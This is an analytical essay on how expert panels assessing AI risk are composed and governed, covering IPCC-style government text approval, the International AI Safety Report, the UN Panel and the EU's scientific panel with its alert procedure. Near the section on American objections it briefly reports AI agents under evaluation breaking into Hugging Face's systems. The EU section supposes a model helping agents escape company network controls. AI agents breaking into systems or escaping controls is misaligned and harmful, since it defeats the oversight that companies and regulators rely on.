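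State control of nominations has drawbacks. When IPBES chose its first expert panel, Yojana Sharma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that the negotiations were tough and that delegates found the pool of government candidates smaller than expected. Governments may also nominate their own employees. The 2025 members included an official from Pakistan's climate ministry and another from Malaysia's wildlife department. Both may be good scientists, but government employees will find it harder to prove that they are independent of governments.

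#### The IPCC Bureau

An elected Bureau of 34 members oversees the IPCC's scientific work. It consists of the Chair, three vice-chairs, and the leaders of three working groups and a task force on greenhouse gas inventories. Only governments can nominate candidates. Under the election procedures in IPCC (2023), each delegation has one vote, and a candidate needs a simple majority.

The 33 regional seats are divided among the World Meteorological Organization's six regions instead of the UN's five groups, and only loosely in proportion to the number of countries. Europe has 8 seats for 52 countries, Africa has 7 for 54, and South America has 4 for 12, so South America has more than twice as many seats per country as Africa.

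Governments fill the posts in order of seniority, according to an IPCC briefing note (2023). Once a region has its full number, officials strike its remaining candidates from later ballots. A strong candidate for a working group can therefore lose their place on the ballot because someone from the same country or a neighbouring one won an earlier post. IISD's *IPCC elects new chair, bureaux to guide its work* reports that in the 2023 election each round could change who was eligible for the next, and that countries "nominated and re-nominated" candidates to ensure effective representation.

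One co-chair of each working group must come from a developing country. At least one must come from a country ready to host the group's support staff, which presumably favours governments with money to spend. Every region must be represented in each working group's leadership. If the result leaves a region out, the Bureau gains a seat.

Agreeing on rules like these takes time. According to IPCC (2018), governments began extensive discussions of the election rules in November 2003 and adopted a compromise text in April 2006. Negotiators went from the zero draft on the UN Panel to the final resolution in only about five months, partly because they left out regional numbers and most of the procedure.

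The Bureau's members choose the authors who write most of the IPCC's reports from people nominated by governments and observer organisations. IAP (2025), a network of science academies with observer status, lists the selection criteria, which include expertise and range of views, geographical representation, gender balance, and a mixture of newcomers and people with IPCC experience. There are no regional quotas for authors.

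The IPCC and IPBES are of limited use as precedents for quotas on the UN Panel. In both bodies, governments distribute a small number of supervisory posts by region, and the supervisors then select a much larger group of authors under looser rules. The UN Panel's 40 members are responsible for both supervising the work and writing the report. A regional quota for them would apply directly to the authors, so any loss of expertise would matter more.

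#### The chemical weapons board

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty that bans these weapons. Its Scientific Advisory Board informs the Director-General about scientific developments that affect the treaty, and the Director-General uses this to advise the member states. OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) lets only states nominate candidates. The Director-General chooses among them, but must consult states and reach a "fair distribution" across regions. Members serve up to two consecutive three-year terms, and only citizens of member states may sit on the board.

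The board adopts its reports by consensus and does not need governments to approve them. If board members cannot agree on a conclusion, the report includes the minority view. The Director-General can dismiss a member for just cause, such as a breach of confidentiality, and must report the dismissal to the member states as appropriate.

Of the four bodies, this one is most like the UN Panel, because an international official picks the experts and states have no power over the text. But states have more say over who joins the board. Every member needs a government's nomination, and the Director-General has to consult governments before choosing, whereas the UN Secretary-General presents them with a finished list. The board's rules on dissent and dismissal are also more explicit than anything in the resolution on the UN Panel.

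#### The chemicals and waste panel

In June 2025, while negotiators in New York were revising the AI resolution, governments meeting in Uruguay founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution. Its design closely follows that of IPBES. Governments nominate candidates for an Interdisciplinary Expert Committee, and a plenary of member states elects equal numbers from each UN region.

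Six months later, the committee still had no agreed size. *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)* (2025), by two members of the Royal Society of Chemistry's delegation to the talks, outlines a version with six seats per region. The two delegates doubt that even 30 to 40 people could cover every relevant discipline, and they propose that the committee consult a wider network of specialists.

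The founding talks are recent evidence of what states do when they control a scientific body's design. States had been negotiating since October 2022, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that they left even part of the panel's objective in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. The disputed words included "for the protection of human health and the environment". Delegates also argued over whether experts on the committee should have policy expertise, and settled on "socioeconomic" expertise.

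These precedents show that governments can choose experts without directing their findings, but not that the UN Panel would be better if governments had nominated all its members. An open call reaches people whose governments would never nominate them, including critics of those governments.

### How governments approve a text

Under text approval, governments must agree to the wording of a report or its summary before the body can publish it. The IPCC's procedure is the best-known example. Its full reports run to many hundreds of pages and few ministers read them, so governments concentrate on the Summary for Policymakers, which covers the main findings in a few dozen pages.

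The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2011) define three forms of government endorsement. "Approval" applies to the summary and means that governments have discussed and agreed on every line. "Adoption" applies to the longer text of the synthesis report, which governments endorse section by section. "Acceptance" applies to the full reports and means that governments consider a report comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed it line by line.

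A summary goes through these steps:

1. Experts hold a scoping meeting and draft an outline, which governments approve.
2. The authors write the chapters and a draft summary. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the authors revise them.
3. Governments receive the final draft of the summary and send written comments before they meet.
4. Delegations and lead authors meet, usually for about a week. They work through the summary sentence by sentence, with the text on a screen. Any delegation can object or propose other wording, and the authors explain whether the chapters support the change.
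5. If delegations cannot agree on a passage, a smaller group works on it separately and brings back a new version.
6. When no delegation objects to any remaining line, governments approve the summary and accept the full report.

The authors reach consensus among themselves by reasoned agreement instead of voting. According to Bommasani, they meet repeatedly, and if they still disagree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods or set out the alternative interpretations.

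Attending the line-by-line approval session gives the authors considerable power to stop a delegation from inserting a claim that the chapters do not support. They have much less power to stop a delegation from removing an uncomfortable finding that the chapters do support, because a shorter summary is still consistent with the full report.

The best evidence on what the procedure changes comes from Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), who compared successive drafts in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. Government review and approval generally made the summaries longer, by between 17% and 53% in recent assessments, but politically sensitive passages shrank when governments failed to agree on them. In one summary that the researchers tracked throughout, most changes came before the approval session, when the authors responded to written comments.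 These changes mainly improved clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes during the session put more weight on policy relevance, fuller examples and the nuances of expert judgement.

These results count against the idea that diplomats simply cut scientific content. But word counts cannot show whether a summary lost the most important findings, and several of the researchers had helped produce IPCC reports.

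The 2014 report on reducing emissions is the usual example of content lost through government approval. Governments could not agree on how to group countries by income, so figures showing emissions by income group were cut from the summary. Supporters of text approval can fairly reply that the full report kept the figures, though opponents can point out that the summary is the part most governments read.

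An AI panel could expect similar disputes over any sentence that compares countries, or that links a particular risk to openly released models, if some governments support the companies that release those models. It would also have less time to settle them, because the UN Panel has to report every year, while the IPCC takes several years over each assessment.

### The Oxford proposal: a council of forty states

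Morse and colleagues tried to keep the political benefits of text approval without giving each state a veto. The Advisory Committee in the UN's zero draft would have had 40 individuals serving in their personal capacity. Morse and colleagues proposed to replace them with 40 member states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. Each region would get three or four seats, 15 to 20 in all, and the rest would be open to any state. They also proposed a norm that countries with leading AI industries always have a seat, because the panel would lose credibility without them.

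The council would have two main powers, along with a say over any budget:

- It would approve the slate of 15 to 20 independent experts who write the report. The Secretary-General's technology office would screen applicants and draw up the slate.
- It would approve the annual report, aiming for consensus but needing only a two-thirds majority.

The experts would write the text without council members, and their version would stand unless the council changed it. A state that disliked a passage could, without anyone's permission, add a footnote recording its dissent. Morse and colleagues compare this to the reservations that states attach to treaties. The state could also propose an amendment to the wording, which would need the support of two-thirds of the council.

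Suppose the experts write that existing safeguards do not reliably stop AI models from helping with cyberattacks, and five governments think this is overstated. All five can add footnotes, but to soften the sentence itself they need a two-thirds majority, which is 27 of the 40 votes. Under consensus, a single government could hold up the sentence.

These figures assume that all 40 states vote and that abstentions count against an amendment. In the General Assembly, a two-thirds majority means two-thirds of the members that vote for or against. If the council used that rule and eight states abstained, 22 votes would pass an amendment and 11 would block one.

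How well the two-thirds threshold protects the experts also depends on who sits on the council, because it offers little protection from a large and united group of states. If the council's membership mirrored the UN's, the 134 countries of the Group of 77 would have about 28 of the 40 seats, one more than they would need to rewrite a sentence over the objections of all other states. The bloc might well split on a scientific question, and the guaranteed places for leading AI countries would change the numbers a little.

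The same rule governs approval of the whole report, so if fourteen states can block changes to the experts' wording, they can also block the report. A group too small to pass an amendment could therefore pressure the experts to change the sentence themselves before the vote by threatening to withhold approval.

Part of the proposal reduces this danger. Every year, each of four working groups would publish a report on its subject and a later update. The groups could release these as public drafts without waiting for the council. If the council then weakened a finding in the annual report, anyone could compare the two versions.

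Morse and colleagues offer two precedents for the council. The International Civil Aviation Organization has a 36-state council that appoints its expert Air Navigation Commission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a 35-state board that approves updates to safety standards. Both suggest that a few dozen governments can supervise technical work without involving every member state. But both organisations set standards, and governments have an obvious right to the final word on those. They are weaker precedents for letting governments vote on whether a scientific finding is true.

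The General Assembly did not adopt the proposal, but it is still the most detailed attempt to design text approval for AI. Governments could return to it when they review the Panel's terms of reference.

### Does consensus produce the weakest common wording?

Critics of consensus argue that if everyone has to agree, the final text contains only what the most reluctant participant will accept. ARTICLE 19's *Informal consultations with stakeholders* (2025), a statement to the negotiators of the UN resolution, warned that consensus risks a "lowest common denominator outcome". The human rights organisation was objecting to consensus within the two committees of the zero draft, but the argument is stronger when governments have to agree, because a government may reject a sentence for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

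Supporters can reply that a cautious sentence approved by every government, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, may be more useful in a negotiation than a bolder one that any of them can disown. This seems right for findings that governments already partly accept. The argument is weaker for a new risk, when an early warning would be most useful but a reluctant government may want the sentence removed altogether.

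Another reply is that a body can require consensus and still report disagreements. The chemical weapons board includes minority views when it cannot agree on a conclusion, and the UN Panel lets a member who refuses to sign off on a report state the disagreement at the end of it. Such rules allow bolder or more sceptical views to get published, but only if someone is willing to dissent openly.

During the talks on the chemicals panel, some delegates wanted to allow voting as a last resort, so that no state could use consensus as a veto. Many others rejected voting on matters of substance, and one argued that voting on science would undermine the panel's legitimacy. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that governments eventually agreed to decide matters of substance by consensus unless the rules of procedure provide otherwise.

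The Oxford proposal is open to the same complaint, since 27 governments could replace a finding that every expert supports. Its footnotes are easier to defend because they let a government state its disagreement in the report, where other governments can judge it, without changing what the experts wrote. Footnotes would not satisfy a government that wants to share ownership of the text, but they would give states a public say with little harm to the science.

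## The case for assessments led by scientists

Governments can already record their dissent in the Safety Report, but they have almost no other power over its text. Each government's nominee may comment on drafts and ask for a footnote. The chair, Bengio, chooses the writers and makes the final decision on every sentence.

One argument for assessments led by scientists is that the chair can recruit people for particular jobs. If a chapter on biological weapons needs someone who has tested how well AI models troubleshoot laboratory work, the chair can recruit that person regardless of their nationality or what their government thinks of them. By contrast, the UN Secretary-General had to fill every seat on the Panel at once, before its members had decided what their report would cover.

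A chair can also change the team without dismissing anyone, because writers join for one edition at a time. Of the 33 writers of the February 2026 edition, 20 had not worked on the January 2025 edition, and only 4 had been among the 16 who wrote the May 2024 interim report. This shows that the team can change quickly, though not that the chair was replacing weak writers, since some earlier writers presumably left for other work. By contrast, members of the UN Panel serve fixed terms, even if the field comes to need different specialists.

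For critics of text approval, the most important argument for assessments led by scientists is that no state has a veto. The United States still had a nominee advising the Safety Report in July 2025. Bengio said the United States commented on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final one, and the report was published anyway. If governments had to approve each line, a dissatisfied government could have delayed the summary or bargained for softer wording. It is unclear whether the United States objected to anything in the text, since it also left the Paris climate agreement and the WHO in January 2026.

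### How the Safety Report is made

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules. The UK government said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired its principles, but it left out the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments. The rules formally cover only the interim report and the first full edition. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page still presented them in July 2025, when work on the second edition was under way, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a process that fits them:

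1. The chair decides the scope, with advice from the Expert Advisory Panel, the group of nominees from governments and international organisations.
2. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The secretariat handles recruitment and advises on the choice of writers.
3. The writers draft their sections, and outside specialists review these early drafts.
4. A combined draft goes to the nominees, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
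5. The secretariat collects the nominees' comments, and the writers and chair decide which comments to act on.
6. If the nominees disagree about the content, the chair and secretariat look for a consensus. If they cannot find one, the chair decides.
7. The nominees receive a near-final version. Any who still disagree may have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

Suppose a nominee thinks a sentence in the draft exaggerates the evidence that AI models help novices make biological weapons. The nominee can send written comments, argue the point at a meeting (the rules call for at least two per report) and try to persuade the other nominees. If the chair still thinks the evidence supports the sentence, it stays, and the nominee can ask for a footnote. The nominee cannot delete the sentence, force a vote, delay publication or demand a different author.

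A good reason to keep the nominees' role this small is that many of them are not obvious judges of whether a technical claim is right. According to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025, about half of the national nominees then in post worked for ministries or state agencies. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and the Japanese nominee was a Sony executive. They can warn the writers how a sentence will sound to a minister, and after publication they are responsible for sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries.

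The interim report's "Differing views" section took up no more than a page, and only the nominees have a right to appear there. The rules give no similar right to a writer who loses an argument with the chair. The report carries a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of any individual contributor, but readers cannot tell which writers disagreed or about what. The UN Panel's experts fare better in this respect because of its sign-off rule.

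### From the interim report to the second edition

| Edition | Experts involved | Who nominated advisers | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Risks of general-purpose AI, with sections on the "global AI divide" and market concentration |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects |
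| Second full edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |

Governments commissioned the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it appeared six months later. In his foreword, Bengio (2024) wrote that it had been important to him that the UK government agreed to give the writers "complete independence".

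Outside review has grown since the interim report, which lists five British organisations that commented, including the government's own AI Safety Institute (now AISI). The 2026 edition lists 18 companies and about 30 civil-society organisations, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences.

Between the two full editions, the team added shorter publications called Key Updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not keep up. Two updates appeared in 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio and 68 co-authors, 2025), came out in November and covers technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

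The biggest change in the 2026 edition was its narrower scope, which no longer includes bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio wrote that the change followed extensive consultation and would help the report complement other work, including the UN Panel's. The edition also has no equivalent of the interim report's sections on the global AI divide and market concentration, although these subjects matter a lot to countries without AI companies of their own. A nominee from such a country could advise against the narrower scope but had no vote on it. Letting a chair set the scope makes it easier to focus a report, and also to drop subjects that some governments care about.

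The UK still hosts the report. It agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home, according to the government's page for the first full edition (Bengio, 2025). A year later the secretariat was still at AISI, with help from Mila, the Montreal AI institute where Bengio works. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff from AISI and five from Mila. The British Crown owns the report, and its credits list no outside funder, so the UK probably pays for most of it, though Mila may pay for its own staff.

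### Who chooses the chair?

The UK government chose the chair in 2023. The 2024 rules give the chair final authority over scope, writers and wording, but they contain no term limit and no procedure for choosing a successor or removing a chair who does the job badly. The writers' independence therefore depends on a promise from the government that hosts them. There is no sign that the UK has broken that promise, but a later government could withdraw staff or funding without editing the text.

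As a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, Bengio has the standing for the job. He is also prominent in a dispute that the report has to describe. He has warned that AI could threaten human survival, while Yann LeCun, who shared the award with him, has dismissed such fears as nonsense. The contributor lists give little support to any suspicion that Bengio, as chair, recruits people who agree with him. The 2026 writers include Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, and the senior advisers include his colleague Arvind Narayanan. The two are best known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive slowly.

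The lists give more support to the worry that authorship follows existing networks. Five organisations that employ writers of the 2026 edition also appear among its civil-society reviewers: the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Alan Turing Institute and SaferAI. Different people may have done the reviewing, but a colleague is less likely than a stranger to challenge the basic approach. Most of the writers' institutions are in North America or Europe, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, though the writers may come from elsewhere. The senior advisers include academics in Brazil, Chile and China, but they do not write the chapters. An open call for writers would bring in people whom the chair's colleagues have never met, while leaving the final choice with the chair.

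States outside the process have less reason to care about the result. The countries that nominate advisers are those the UK invited to Bletchley Park in 2023, except the United States, so 164 of the UN's 193 members have no nominee. These states have no official whose job is to promote the findings at home, and they may regard the report as a British project. Even Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), who rely on the report for their account of AI's risks in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, write that the UK's institute published it and class it among "government-led initiatives".

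The American withdrawal is the harder case, because the United States had a nominee from the start and still withdrew. It had no veto, so its withdrawal didn't stop the report, but the report now lacks the endorsement of the government with the most direct authority over the leading developers.

### Consensus from a conference

A research community could also organise itself without a government picking anyone. Bommasani, who helped write the interim report and both full editions of the Safety Report, proposed in October 2025 that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should lead in forming scientific consensus on questions that matter for policy.

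He starts from the premise that a synthesis can only report agreement that already exists. He considers the Safety Report the best synthesis available and thinks it should stick to that task, because it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He sees a need for a separate process in which researchers argue about a disputed question until they agree, or at least agree on what would settle it. He thinks the summits where governments discuss AI are too political for this. He points out that the American vice-president came to the 2023 summit to talk about the full range of AI risks, while her successor said at the 2025 summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

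He would ask NeurIPS, for example, which tests of AI models are valid enough for a law to rely on. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to test their models with "state of the art" methods, but researchers have not agreed which methods qualify. He would also ask whether laws should single out models by the amount of computing power used to train them. An American executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others think they track risk poorly, and a third group would use them only together with other measures.

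Bommasani recommends starting with cheap pilots:

- a standing working group that meets throughout the year and presents its conclusions at the conference
- a trial track for papers that aim at consensus, such as surveys of researchers' views or analyses of why studies conflict
- a public debate on a disputed question, with surveys of the community before and after the conference

NeurIPS can gather researchers, since more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024 and the 2025 conference received over 25,000 submissions. Bommasani expects some researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, or that AI researchers are too divided to agree. He replies that climate scientists were also bitterly divided when the IPCC began, and that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. His example is the danger of releasing models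 openly. Experts disagree about how great it is, but according to the Safety Report they broadly agree that the right measure is the extra risk compared with what people could do anyway.

This seems a promising way to settle narrow technical questions, such as which tests to trust, but it is less convincing as a model for a whole assessment. Machine-learning researchers have no special authority on jobs, law or child safety, and large attendance does not make a conference representative of the people who study those subjects. Surveys would show what researchers believe but would not weigh the evidence. NeurIPS also depends heavily on industry money. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review, but those rules deal with individual reviewers, and here a whole industry would have a stake in the answer.

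He also concedes that scientists who seek consensus favour expected outcomes that they can quantify, and may play down extreme possibilities. Opponents of government approval tend to blame this problem on diplomats. Experts on AI disagree most about the extreme risks, so a consensus process could weaken the passages on those risks even if no government took part.

The May 2026 meeting behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* was a smaller gathering, with more than 100 people from 13 countries. They discussed what technical safety researchers should study and left research on AI policy out of scope. Researchers can agree on such priorities fairly easily, because endorsing them is a much smaller commitment than endorsing a judgement about how dangerous current systems are.

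### A panel that set itself up

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) has gone further than NeurIPS towards running its own assessments. Its founders proposed it at a Nobel Prize summit in 2021. Thirty scientists met in Oxford the following year to plan its structure, and in 2023 the founders registered it as a charity in Zurich. They did not want it to be run by member states or have direct ties to industry.

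More than 500 researchers from 75 countries now belong to IPIE. A small board of trustees governs it, and permanent committees handle methods, ethics and membership. Temporary panels produce the assessments, each on its own subject. The first panel dealt with standards for auditing AI systems, and others have covered AI and peacebuilding and AI and economic inclusion. In 2025 IPIE published an assessment of how AI had affected 50 elections worldwide.

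This structure has an advantage over a fixed panel of 40 because the committees keep their experience between assessments, while each new question gets specialists chosen for it. The spread of countries also suggests that a scientist-led body can recruit widely without regional quotas, though a large membership does not show who writes any particular assessment.

IPIE's weakness is its position outside government. No state asked for its reports or has promised to discuss them, so it has to win attention for each one. It has had some success, presenting an annual survey of experts during the UN General Assembly's meetings and helping to found a group of states, led by Brazil, that works on the integrity of information about climate change. But its subject, the information environment, overlaps only partly with frontier AI, and its secretariat of ten would struggle to produce an assessment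 as broad as the Safety Report. Its independence from companies hasn't solved the problem of access either, since it still has to ask them for better data.

### Two reports, one chair

Governments can support more than one kind of assessment. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposes that the UN produce a broad assessment with its member states closely involved, while independent scientists continue to lead a separate, narrower report on the risks of advanced AI. Involving governments would give the broad report political acceptance, while the narrow one could be produced faster and go into more technical depth. Robert Trager, one of the paper's co-authors, later helped write the Oxford proposal for a council of 40 states, which makes more sense as a design for the UN's assessment than as a rule for every assessment.

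Governments and scientists have carried out about half of the plan. The UN Panel covers seven broad themes, and the Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to make room for it. But UN member states have no power over the Panel's text, so scientists now lead both reports, and neither offers the political commitment that text approval was supposed to bring. The reports also overlap. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* describes the Panel's findings on malicious use and on the difficulty of controlling highly autonomous systems, both central to the Safety Report.

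Two overlapping reports could serve as a check on each other, but Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Amandeep Gill also has ties to both. His office coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, and he was the UN's nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel in 2025. Moving the work to NeurIPS would not fully remove the overlap, since Bengio sits on the conference's advisory board.

Bengio makes the final decision on the Safety Report, but on the UN Panel he shares the chair and cannot block a finding that the others support. Even so, a government that finds the same conclusion in both reports should not count it as two independent confirmations. The Panel drew on the Safety Report's synthesis, so if the Safety Report's writers misread a study, the Panel could easily have repeated their mistake.

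The simplest remedy would be to appoint a new chair for the Safety Report. Bengio would keep his seat on the UN Panel, and the UK and its partners could make the change between editions. They would have to decide how to choose a successor, which their published rules have never covered. If they wanted to keep him in both posts, the UN Panel could ask specialists with no role in the Safety Report to review the chapters where the two overlap.

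## The case for advisers attached to national or regional authorities

Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report can make a company answer a question, and governments are free to ignore both. Some critics would rather attach expert advisers to a national or regional authority that has power of its own. The US government wants decisions about AI to be made domestically or among allies because it distrusts the UN. Supporters of the European Union's approach don't object to the UN, but they think advice matters most when it can start an investigation.

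### The American objection

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission to the UN, explained the American position in February 2026, when the General Assembly voted on the Panel's members. According to UNRIC, the United States wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that Lovelace also objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, and said her country would not cede authority to "international bodies that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes".

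The charge of overreach seems weak if it is about the Panel's powers, because the Panel has none over companies or states. The resolution calls for non-prescriptive reports, and the co-chairs declined to recommend policies when they presented the first report in Geneva in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the Panel's work on evidence.

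The charge is stronger as a prediction. A scientific finding can help lead to rules because governments that want the UN to regulate AI will cite it. In September the Panel published a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI platform. According to the UN Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security. An American official could reasonably read that as a UN body arguing for a larger UN role. A defender of the Panel could answer that the United States wants the UN to return to collective security, among other tasks. Changing the Panel's membership or procedures would not settle this dispute, which is about what the UN is for.

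The complaint about transparency is stronger. The three UN bodies that screened the candidates now staff the Panel's secretariat, so they were screening people they would later work with, and the UN has published no shortlist or scores. The Group of 77 (2026), which had also called for a transparent, merit-based selection, welcomed the Secretary-General's list, but it could approve of the list without knowing how officials chose it. The UN could meet this complaint by publishing how it weighed the criteria, without moving the Panel.

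The distribution of seats is fairly reassuring on authoritarian influence. China and Russia, the two countries Lovelace most likely had in mind, have three of the 40 seats. Song Haitao and Wang Jian are from China, and Andrei Neznamov, over whom Ukraine abstained, is from Russia. The United States has two members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado linguist. Three members cannot push through or block a finding, and no government can edit the text.

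Governments could still influence the Panel in less visible ways. Serving in a personal capacity protects a member less if their government controls their employer, and colleagues who want consensus may soften a sentence on state surveillance to avoid an argument. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because the Panel's discussions are confidential. Such influence would more realistically remove or weaken a few sentences than produce a UN body that promotes "controlled surveillance societies", as Lovelace put it.

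Most American allies were not persuaded, and those in Europe and Asia generally voted for the list. The representative of Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, called on the members to uphold the Panel's scientific excellence and independence, which she said would be "essential to its legitimacy". These governments shared some of the American worry about independence but chose to support the Panel while pressing it on the issue.

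Lovelace proposed instead that "like-minded nations" work together. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The United States took part in the Global Dialogue the following month, but only at the working level. Tanner and colleagues report that its speaker, Katie Strickland of the White House science and technology office, talked about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. She does not seem to have repeated the attack on the Panel. Lovelace had objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves some room for a reformed one.

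A coalition for growth does not provide scientific advice, however, and countries outside it still need a source of that advice. The coalition may also do little to limit Chinese influence. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to host. If American officials take less part in the UN's work on AI, Chinese officials will also have more opportunity to influence that work.

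### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, with help from its AI Office. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts (the EU panel), which advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and can formally warn it of a danger. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, ranked the EU panel among Europe's most influential bodies in digital governance before it had any members. In spring 2026, The EU AI Act Newsletter summarised a proposal to combine "UK-style technical expertise with EU regulatory power", partly by strengthening the EU panel.

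The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for the EU panel, which may have up to 60 members. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The Commission sets the selection criteria, issues a public call for applicants and chooses the members. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gets one to three members, provided that someone from the country meets the criteria and the panel still covers the expertise it needs. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. The Commission can fill vacancies from a reserve list of qualified applicants who were not selected.

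The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026 and filled all 60 seats. According to the nationalities on its list, 49 members come from the 30 countries, one more than the minimum. Every country except Liechtenstein has at least one member. The other 11 members include two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one from China. One of the Canadians is Bengio, who now advises the EU in addition to his two other posts. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

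The EU's rules are strict about ties to AI companies. During their term, members may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. The resolution on the UN Panel has no such ban. But the EU's ban applies only during the term, so someone can join soon after leaving a developer or go to work for one afterwards. Members must also declare other interests, including relevant ones held by close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. They must declare shares in an AI company, but the regulation does not expressly forbid owning them.

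Members of the EU panel are much less independent of the Commission. It appoints the chair on their recommendation, decides who works on each task, supplies the secretariat and can dismiss members who break the rules. The panel can adopt its rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* identifies one member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, as Lead Scientific Adviser, presumably to the AI Office. None of this is sinister in a body that exists to help a regulator, but members who think the Commission is enforcing the law too timidly depend on it for their next term.

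### From evidence to an alert

The EU panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. Suppose that several members suspect a widely used model of helping AI agents escape the controls on company networks in a number of EU countries. An alert would go through these steps:

1. **Evidence.** Members can begin work on their own initiative, using published research and companies' own disclosures. If three of them ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing, whose conclusions must be public. To see a developer's private documents, the member leading the task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.
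2. **Drafting.** The European Commission's *Article 90* gives the text of the law on alerts. Members need "reason to suspect" either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it qualifies as a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a point of contact at the company.
3. **Vote.** At least half of the members plus one, or 31 of 60, must agree.
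4. **Decision.** The AI Office has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks do not start until the alert is complete.
5. **Investigation.** If the AI Office goes ahead, it informs the AI Board, where member states are represented. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model itself and request changes. A rapporteur and two other members of the panel advise it.
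6. **Consequences.** Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling would be €600 million.

An alert could also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities for this classification if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its impact is equivalent (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The developer would then have to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The panel's alerts could be useful here because experts may notice that a model has become dangerous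 before anyone has worked out how much computing power went into it.

Under this procedure, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see documents that the Commission obtains from a developer, so the other 57 members may have to vote on an alert without reading the best evidence for it. Only an officially appointed rapporteur can request documents, and members who start work on an alert themselves may not have one. Under the regulation, members are also paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. If the Commission is reluctant to look into a problem, the panel can still send an alert, but it would probably have to rely on public evidence and unpaid work.

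The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation does not require the Office to give reasons when it closes an alert. Nor does the regulation clearly require anyone to publish alerts. Requiring the Office to give the panel written reasons, and to publish a version without trade secrets, would make warnings harder to suppress.

### What the EU panel has done so far

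There is no public record of an alert up to late November 2026. The Commission's reports on the panel's meetings mention none, although there may have been an unpublished one.

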